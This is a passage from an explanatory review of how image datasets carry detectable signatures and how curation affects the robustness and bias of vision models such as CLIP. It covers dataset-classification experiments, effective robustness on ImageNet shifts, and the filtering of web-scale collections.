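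Liu and He tested all 20 possible groups of three collections, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four, at 62.8% to 72.1%, are the only groups that contain both DataComp and LAION. A network that always recognised the third collection and guessed between these two would score 66.7%, so the networks could barely tell them apart. Both collections come from Common Crawl, and their makers used CLIP to select pictures that matched their captions. Two collections with the same source and a similar filter therefore have nearly the same signature, which is good evidence that the signature comes from curation.

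Memorising the training pictures cannot explain these results. When Liu and He split YFCC at random into three fake datasets, a network could memorise 10,000 pictures from each, but it still scored about 33% on new ones. With 100,000 pictures from each, it could not even learn the training set. On the real datasets, accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training pictures per dataset to 84.7% with a million.

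They also trained a network to tell ImageNet's validation pictures from those of ImageNetV2, an attempt to copy the original procedure. The network was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have detected ImageNetV2's greater share of hard pictures, but it may also have detected newer cameras or a change in how Flickr saved its files, which might not affect recognition. The result therefore doesn't explain why models score lower on ImageNetV2.

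The six collections have no common set of labels, so Liu and He could not repeat the 2011 car experiment directly. Instead, they trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture and measured the error on each collection. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest error. The YFCC network's error was 1.76 on YFCC and 2.76 on LAION, where the LAION network's error was 1.78. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures, had the lowest average error.

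The differences were much smaller when the networks had to fill in hidden parts of a picture. How much worse a network does on another collection therefore depends on the task, and neither kind of error measures how many objects it would fail to recognise.

### Removing colour, texture or meaning

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the differences that let a network tell datasets apart. They converted pictures from YFCC, CC and DataComp into versions that keep only some of the information, then trained a new network on each version. The network trained on unaltered pictures scored 82.0%, slightly less than Liu and He's because it was trained for less time.

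| What the network saw | Accuracy (guessing: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Picture compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Broad light and dark areas only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Map giving the kind of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
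| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

No single kind of information is essential. Networks do well without colour, without fine detail and even without the picture itself. Average colour helps mainly because YFCC's pictures are darker. Cutting the pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffling them hardly reduced accuracy, so small areas contain most of the information needed to identify the dataset.

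The captions are the best evidence that the collections differ in content, because a sentence about a man beside a food truck contains no traces of a camera or a file format. Zeng and colleagues also fed the captions to an image generator and trained a network to tell which collection each resulting picture's caption came from. The network correctly identified the collection 58.1% of the time, even though the same software had made every picture.

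YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds, and CC has some of both. These differences fit the collections' origins. YFCC's pictures come from Flickr, where people upload personal photographs and landscapes, while DataComp's makers favoured pictures similar to ImageNet's, which usually have one main object.

The result for outlines is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues conclude that object shapes differ substantially between the collections. But the software that draws the outlines may also produce different lines for a small, blurry picture than for a large, sharp one, so the outlines could reveal a picture's original size.

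### Content or picture size?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the pictures' original size explains much of the accuracy in these tests. Networks receive every picture at the same size, here 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a picture 100 pixels wide makes it smooth, while shrinking one 640 pixels wide keeps it sharp. DataComp has many pictures about 100 pixels wide and CC has many about 640 pixels wide, so a network could identify the collection from smoothness alone.

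They tested this with YFCC, CC and DataComp in three ways, and the figures here are for ConvNeXt V2:

1. They showed the trained network meaningless computer-made textures. It assigned 808 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when they were 100 pixels wide, and 510 of 1,000 to CC when they were 640 pixels wide.
2. They shrank every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which should hide some of the traces of the original size. After training on these pictures, accuracy was 70.91%, compared with 84.21% normally.
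3. They resized each picture to 224 pixels and back again, subtracted the result from the original, and trained a network on the difference alone. It scored 88.46%.

The first experiment shows that the network uses size when it has no other cues. The other two are less clear. Shrinking a picture also removes real detail, so some of the 13-point drop may be unrelated to traces of resizing. Liu and He had reduced their pictures further, to 64 by 64 pixels, and still got 78.4%, though with 100 times as many training pictures. In the third experiment, the difference between the two versions is greatest along the edges of objects, so it contains some of the picture's content. The difference should also be nearly blank for small pictures, which makes the original size unusually easy to detect.

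Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content without training on the names of the datasets:

1. Describe each picture with DINOv2, a network that learned without labels to give similar descriptions to different crops and colourings of the same picture.
2. Reduce each description to 20 numbers.
3. Let a program sort the pictures into three clusters of similar ones.
4. Match the clusters to the three collections in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

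To check whether the method ignores size, they also applied it to DataComp pictures and copies of them that software had enlarged and sharpened.

| Method, all using DINOv2 | YFCC, CC and DataComp (guessing: 33.3%) | Originals and enlarged copies (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain part of the network on the dataset names | 85.67% | 95.36% |
| Train a simple classifier on fixed features | 66.91% | 76.61% |
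| Cluster without the dataset names | 46.95% | 50.01% |

The clusters did not reflect the enlargement, but both trained classifiers detected it. On CIFAR-10, clustering recovered the ten classes with 81.80% accuracy, so the method can find differences in content when they are large. Saleknia and Sabokrou call the 46.95% "near-chance" and conclude that trained classifiers make the collections seem far more different in content than they are.

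But 46.95% is almost 14 points above chance, and clustering can miss real differences. Suppose two datasets each consist half of dogs and half of cars, and only the first shows its dogs on leads. Two clusters would probably separate dogs from cars, which gives 50%, the same as guessing. A classifier that detected the leads could place every dog correctly and guess on the cars, for 75%. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried two to ten clusters, and the match with the datasets stayed weak, but ten groups is still very coarse for pictures from the whole web.

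Zeng and colleagues' captions identify the collection 63.8% of the time, which suggests that a picture's content reveals more about its source than clustering indicates. This figure could be slightly too high, because the model that wrote the captions may describe blurry pictures differently. The gap between 63.8% and 82.0% could come from traces of size and processing, or from content that a one-sentence caption leaves out.

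### Camera traces in networks trained for other tasks

A network's features can carry these signatures even if it was never trained to name datasets. Liu and He took a network trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, kept its features fixed and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier told pictures from YFCC, CC and DataComp apart with 76.2% accuracy. This result does not show that the signatures would influence the network's answers about what is in a picture.

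A trace that is the same for every class, like the centring of MNIST's digits, cannot help a network choose between classes. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that traces vary with content. In LAION, for example, photographers tend to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land. In ImageNet, the link between a picture's class and its JPEG compression is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The link is 0.067 in the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on that version were consistently more sensitive to such traces.

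*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studies vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. It tests vision-language models (including CLIP and SigLIP), supervised networks (ViT and ConvNeXt) and networks trained without labels (DINO and DINOv2). Its first measure is how well a simple classifier can identify the camera or the image processing from those numbers, without retraining the encoder.

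The second measure is how much the traces change the encoder's predictions about content. The researchers label a test picture by finding the most similar training pictures. In one run, training pictures of the test picture's class are processed the same way as the test picture, and those of all other classes are processed differently. In the other run, this is reversed. If processing had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both runs. For cameras, the task is to find a matching picture taken with a different type of camera, and the unrelated pictures come either from the same type of camera as the first picture or from a different type.

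The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last column is for the same network trained with added colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey.

| Measure | Guessing | Usual training | With extra alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the JPEG compression level | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Reads the amount of resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Reads the camera's manufacturer | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
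| Change in accuracy due to JPEG compression | – | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Change in accuracy due to resizing | – | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Change in accuracy due to camera type | – | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Accuracy on ImageNet's classes | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% |

(The 11.1% figure holds only if the nine manufacturers are equally common.) Traces of the camera and the processing change predictions about content, but only by a few points, even though these traces correlate with the classes much more strongly in the test than they would in ordinary pictures. Vision-language models and the supervised ConvNeXt were the most sensitive encoders. DINOv2 was among the least sensitive, probably because its training includes the alterations in the last column.

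Those alterations also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Fewer camera traces may be part of the reason, but Hermann and colleagues found that similar alterations make a network rely less on texture, which would also help with sketches.

To test whether networks become sensitive to compression because it is linked to class, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training pictures. They assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of its pictures that received this setting, while the rest received a random one. As the share rose, networks became more sensitive to compression, and also to resizing and camera type. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on normal test pictures but rose on those recompressed like the training set, so the networks were using compression as a shortcut. A weak link, like the one ImageNet has naturally, caused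 no noticeable loss of accuracy.

The researchers also tracked the traces through the layers of ResNet-50. After ordinary training, the traces were easiest to read in the middle layers and harder in the deeper ones, so the network seems to discard much of the information that does not help it predict labels. After training with a strong link between compression and class, the traces became easier to read all the way through the network. Training a network to name datasets also rewards keeping every trace, because any difference between the datasets helps to tell them apart. The network's high accuracy proves that a dataset has a detectable signature, but a network trained to recognise dogs may make little use of that signature.

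## Web-scale training sets: CLIP and its successors

OpenAI trained CLIP, a vision-language model released in 2021, on 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the web. Nobody had to write a class list or pay workers to check labels. CLIP loses much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained networks do when the test pictures change, and researchers have tried to find out whether this is because of the captions or the pictures.

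### Learning from captions

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. As OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that introduced the model, describes it, training consists of matching each picture with its own text among 32,768 randomly chosen ones. The penalty for picture i is:

penalty = −log [exp(t × sᵢᵢ) / (exp(t × sᵢ₁) + … + exp(t × sᵢₙ))]

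Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between picture i and text j, n is the number of texts, and t is a learned positive number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. If t × s is 5 for the picture's own text and 3 for the only other text, the fraction is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. The penalty falls when the picture moves closer to its own text or further from the others. A second penalty compares each text with the pictures in the same way. Researchers call this kind of penalty a contrastive loss.

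To classify a picture with CLIP, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the text most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures that ResNet-50 was trained on. People still influence the result through how they word the texts. OpenAI says that finding a good wording can take trial and error, which requires some labelled pictures for testing.

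CLIP still depends on what its training pictures showed. It scored only 88% on MNIST, while LeNet-5 exceeds 99% after training on MNIST's own digits. CLIP also had trouble telling car models, aircraft variants and flower species apart. This may be partly because it was trained to match each photograph to its own text among random others, which rarely included a text about, for example, a very similar car model.

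### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on other test sets too, so a high score on shifted pictures may only mean that it is a good ImageNet model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test set − accuracy predicted from the original test set

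The prediction comes from a line fitted to the results of ordinary ImageNet-trained models. Taori and colleagues fit their line to log odds, but Recht and colleagues' simpler line for ImageNetV2 (1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2) is enough for an example. Models A and B in the table are hypothetical and use Taori and colleagues' figures. The third model has roughly ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy and the six-point drop on ImageNetV2 that *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports for CLIP. Most ImageNet models drop by 12 points.

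| Model | Original test set | Shifted test set | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |
| CLIP | 76% | 70% | 64.2% | +5.8 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate than A on the shifted pictures, but an ordinary model with B's ImageNet accuracy would do better still.

Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a model can increase its effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Suppose an ordinary model scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, exactly on the line. If it replaces one answer in eight with a random guess, its scores fall to about 70% and 60%. The line predicts 57.5% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 70% on ImageNet, so its effective robustness has risen from 0 to 2.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a change raises the model's accuracy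 on the shifted pictures.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used a technique meant to make them robust. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so a large collection was not enough by itself.

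CLIP's gains were much larger. OpenAI says CLIP narrowed the gap between performance on ImageNet and on distribution-shifted images by up to 75%. Taesiri and colleagues later found that a version of CLIP beat ResNet-50 by 30 points on ObjectNet, although the two were almost equal on ImageNet.

### What happens when CLIP studies for ImageNet

OpenAI suspected that benchmark scores overstate the ability of ordinary models because these models are trained on examples from the same benchmark. To test this, its researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not improve.

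This result fits the suspicion, since a gain of that size on ImageNet would normally come with a gain elsewhere. It also complicates the measure, because CLIP's effective robustness fell although its features had not changed and it recognised about as many of the shifted pictures as before. Part of CLIP's original advantage therefore came from its low ImageNet score. Ordinary models raise their ImageNet scores by learning patterns specific to the dataset, probably including some of its wrong labels, as the 2026 reannotation indicates. Zero-shot CLIP never learned these patterns. But this can explain only part of the difference, because CLIP also beats ImageNet-trained networks outright on ObjectNet.

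### Training with and without captions

Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and ordinary models that could explain its robustness: the amount of data, how the images were chosen, the captions used in training, the text describing each class at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the amount of data by citing earlier experiments in which training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

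To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both class labels and original texts, so they built ImageNet-Captions, the set of recovered Flickr texts that Shirali and Hardt later used. It covers 463,622 ImageNet training pictures, and 94% of the texts contain the name of the class. Fang and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on these pictures with the texts, as CLIP does, and another with the class labels.

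The network trained on captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, and the one trained on labels scored 48.7%. On most of the shifted test sets, both followed roughly the same line, so the captions added no effective robustness. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP model, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

This experiment uses the same pictures for both networks, so it is the cleanest comparison of captions with labels. However, both networks had low accuracy. The caption-trained network scored 9.1% on ObjectNet and 2.7% on sketches, which leaves little room for a robust model to stand out. ImageNet's workers had also approved the pictures for a class, so captions could teach the network that "pillow" covers round pillows only if some of the approved pictures showed them.

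Fang and colleagues' second experiment used more varied pictures. YFCC-15M has about 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions, and CLIP models trained on it do have effective robustness. The researchers tried to get the same result almost without language:

1. They started from a network that had learned to match altered copies of the same YFCC picture, without seeing any text.
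2. They searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. If a picture's text named exactly one class, that became its label. This gave 1.7 million labelled pictures in 953 classes, with 280,351 in the largest class and one in the smallest.
3. They trained the network further on these labels as an ordinary classifier.

The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model of the same design, trained on all the pictures and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, even though the classifier used text from only 11% of the pictures, and only to look up names.

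The texts still affected the curation, because they determined which Flickr pictures entered YFCC-15M and which of those got a label. Fang and colleagues accept that text has an indirect role of this kind. They think the variety of the training pictures produces the robustness, and captions make it easier to train on varied pictures because nobody has to label them consistently.

They found that the remaining two differences, the class texts and the contrastive loss, had little effect. Some of the more than one hundred changes they tried to the class texts raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing random guesses into the predictions would have. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses but without text had little or no effective robustness.

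Fang and colleagues ruled out other explanations and concluded that the choice of training pictures explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. This reasoning cannot show which property of the pictures matters. They call CLIP's pictures more diverse, but they did not vary diversity separately from the other differences between ImageNet and Flickr or the web.

### Removing pictures that resemble the tests

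CLIP may do well on the shifted test sets because its 400 million web training pictures include some much like the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed pictures from LAION-400M until its closest matches to the test pictures were no closer than ImageNet's, then trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches cannot be the main explanation.

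The reduced collection still contained many drawings and paintings, excluding only those too similar to a test picture. An ImageNet-trained network has seen very few, because ImageNet's instructions excluded them. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions, and they concluded that much of CLIP's success on renditions comes from training on similar pictures.

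A test on sketches is thus a severe shift for an ImageNet-trained network and a mild one for CLIP. This difference cannot explain CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs. That advantage could come from a wider range of viewpoints, rooms or cameras in CLIP's training data, but these experiments do not separate the possible causes.

### Six ways to fill the same thousand classes

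CLIP differs from an ImageNet-trained network in many ways, so smaller experiments can be more informative. In *SELECT*, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected pictures for ImageNet's 1,000 classes by five other methods and trained identical networks on each set. Two sets came from LAION's web pictures, one by searching for pictures similar to each ImageNet picture and the other, an enlarged version of LAIONet, by searching for the class names. A third set came from Open Images, whose labels were checked by people. The last two contained pictures generated by Stable Diffusion.

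The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, average accuracy on five natural shifts (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A), and the average result after further training on 11 other tasks.

| Training set | Pictures | ImageNet | Natural shifts | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 33.4% | 41.2% |
| LAION, search by picture | 0.8 million | 59.6% | 23.2% | 41.1% |
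| LAION, search by class name | 1.0 million | 55.7% | 26.0% | 39.1% |
| Open Images | 1.2 million | 42.3% | 21.8% | 44.1% |
| Generated from ImageNet pictures | 1.2 million | 25.2% | 11.4% | 39.2% |
| Generated from class names | 1.2 million | 23.7% | 10.1% | 35.9% |

Training on ImageNet clearly gives the best results in the first two columns. Feuer and colleagues call ImageNet's curation the gold standard, but the ImageNet column favours the network trained on ImageNet. The same procedure produced the training and test pictures, so ImageNet's label habits and typical framing help only that network. The shifted sets also share ImageNet's class definitions, and ImageNetV2's makers copied its procedure.

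The networks rank differently on the tasks in the last column, which have their own classes. The Open Images network comes first, although it is 36 points behind on ImageNet. The network trained on pictures found by picture search nearly matches the ImageNet network, with fewer training pictures. Someone choosing a training set by ImageNet accuracy would have rejected the best one for these tasks.

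Training on the LAION set collected by picture search gives higher accuracy on ImageNet than training on the one collected by class name, but lower accuracy on the shifted sets. Feuer and colleagues suggest that a name such as "polar bear" covers a wide range of pictures, whereas a search that starts from ImageNet's pictures can hardly find anything more varied than ImageNet. Their explanation agrees with Shirali and Hardt's argument that choosing pictures by their text keeps a class varied.

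Open Images has very uneven classes, which is largely why models trained on it do badly on ImageNet. It covers only 962 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and about three-quarters of those count as having few pictures under the researchers' threshold of 500. To separate the effect of this imbalance from that of the pictures themselves, Feuer and colleagues mixed pictures from the two datasets. In this experiment, a model trained on a balanced set of 1.3 million pictures, 28% of them from Open Images, scored 69.1% on ImageNet and 31.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 74.5% and 30.7% for a model trained on the same number of pictures from ImageNet alone. With 100 classes, replacing 38% of the ImageNet pictures with ones from Open Images lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.3% to 82.5% and raised accuracy on the shifted sets from 40.6% to 43.1%.

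The gains on shifted pictures are small, but unlike the main comparison, the mixing experiment keeps the sets nearly equal in size and balance. It shows that adding pictures from a second source can make a network slightly better on unfamiliar pictures while lowering its benchmark score.

### How web-scale collections are filtered

OpenAI selected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs from the web, although it describes the data as unfiltered. Its researchers looked for texts containing any of about 500,000 search terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term to keep common subjects from dominating the dataset. ImageNet's creators made the same kinds of decisions about queries and class sizes.

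Later collections mostly use a trained model to choose image-caption pairs, as LAION did with CLIP. Such a filter can also remove accurate pairs that CLIP scores poorly. For instance, if CLIP does not recognise a straw mat as a bed, it may reject a correctly captioned photograph of one, and the next model then has fewer chances to learn that a straw mat can be a bed.

*DataComp* turned the choice of filter into a competition. As Feuer and colleagues describe it, the organisers fix the model and training method, and participants choose a subset of a large pool of web images. The organisers then score the resulting model zero-shot on 38 datasets. These include ImageNet and several shifted versions of it, so a filter that suits ImageNet's classes has an advantage.

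The organisers' own filter used this by combining CLIP's similarity score with a preference for pictures resembling ImageNet's. A model trained on the selected pictures can be zero-shot on ImageNet, meaning it never used ImageNet's labels, and part of its score can still come from ImageNet's influence on the filter. The preference may also help on other web datasets, since models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on those too. It is riskier for cluttered rooms or satellite pictures, which the filter is more likely to discard.

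### Current filters on tests of bias

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public vision-language models trained on 24 datasets. Besides ImageNet, they used two tests in which a misleading clue accompanies the right answer:

- **CelebA** asks whether a celebrity has blonde hair. Gender is the misleading clue, and models usually do worst on blonde men.
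- **UrbanCars** asks whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Software has pasted each car onto a city or country background together with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

UrbanCars therefore has eight groups of pictures (2 types of car × 2 backgrounds × 2 kinds of object). The score is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any of the eight groups. A model with 95% accuracy on seven groups and 40% on the eighth scores 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

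ImageNet accuracy predicted these scores poorly. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The next table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
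| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The amount of training data is the strongest predictor on both tests of bias, though not on ImageNet. But newer models are often larger, use finer patches and are trained on more data, so these properties tend to go together.

Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it was better in 10 and worse in 16. On UrbanCars it was better in 12, worse in 13 and equal in one, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

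The 26 comparisons come from only 11 series of models, so they are not independent. Between the smallest and largest models, the UrbanCars score rose in four series, fell in six and stayed the same in one. It fell in all five series trained on WebLI, a Google collection of 10 billion image-text pairs, and in only one of the other six. A larger model therefore does not reliably score higher on this test, but the average drop may reflect the WebLI series more than size in general.

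### Whether better filtering explains the differences

The ranking of the training sets changes with the test. These are averages over all the models trained on each set:

| Training set | Selection of pairs | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN-5B | Network trained to filter | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| DFN-2B | Network trained to filter | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
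| DFNDR-2B | As DFN, with added outputs of other models | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Balanced by subject | 77.4% | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| DataComp-1B | CLIP similarity and likeness to ImageNet | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Described as unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| LAION-2B | Loose filter by CLIP similarity | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |

The figures reported by Sarridis and colleagues do not support their claim that "curation alone" explains the 25-point gap on UrbanCars between DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B. DFN-2B uses the same kind of filter as DFNDR-2B but scores 16 points lower, so DFNDR-2B's lead may come more from the outputs added from other models, or from the design of the networks trained on it, than from selection. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated, yet it scores below CommonCrawl-2.5B. The label "unfiltered" for CommonCrawl-2.5B is also doubtful,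 because models trained on it beat LAION-2B's on ImageNet. These may be MetaCLIP models, whose training pairs were selected and balanced.

Some published results allow a fairer comparison, between CLIP models of the same basic size with 16-pixel patches. On UrbanCars, the model trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scores 70.8% and the one trained on DataComp-1B scores 61.2%, which reverses the order of the averages. The models trained on LAION-2B and LAION-400M score 67.2% and 66.4%, even though LAION-2B has five times as many pairs. The model trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs scores 51.2%, and the one trained on MetaCLIP-400M, an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's selection, scores 71.2%. The ImageNet scores of these last two models differ by less than three points.

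A 20-point gap between two collections meant to be alike suggests the UrbanCars score is unstable. With only two possible answers, a model slightly biased towards "country" does worse on every group of city cars, even if it distinguishes the cars well. The wording of the class texts can cause this bias. The main test used a single sentence template with three kinds of car per class, as in "a photo of a sedan car". When Sarridis and colleagues used the 80 templates from their ImageNet test instead, the correlation between a model's size and its UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is weak but, with 194 models, unlikely to be chance. The correlation with the amount of training data was 0.49.

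They also looked at the groups separately. When the background and the added object both suited the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. When both suggested the wrong answer, it was only 0.16. For the amount of training data, the correlations with accuracy were 0.53 and 0.54 in the same two groups. Larger models seem to be better mainly at pictures in which the surroundings help, while models trained on more pictures are also better when the surroundings mislead, as with a pickup in a city street.
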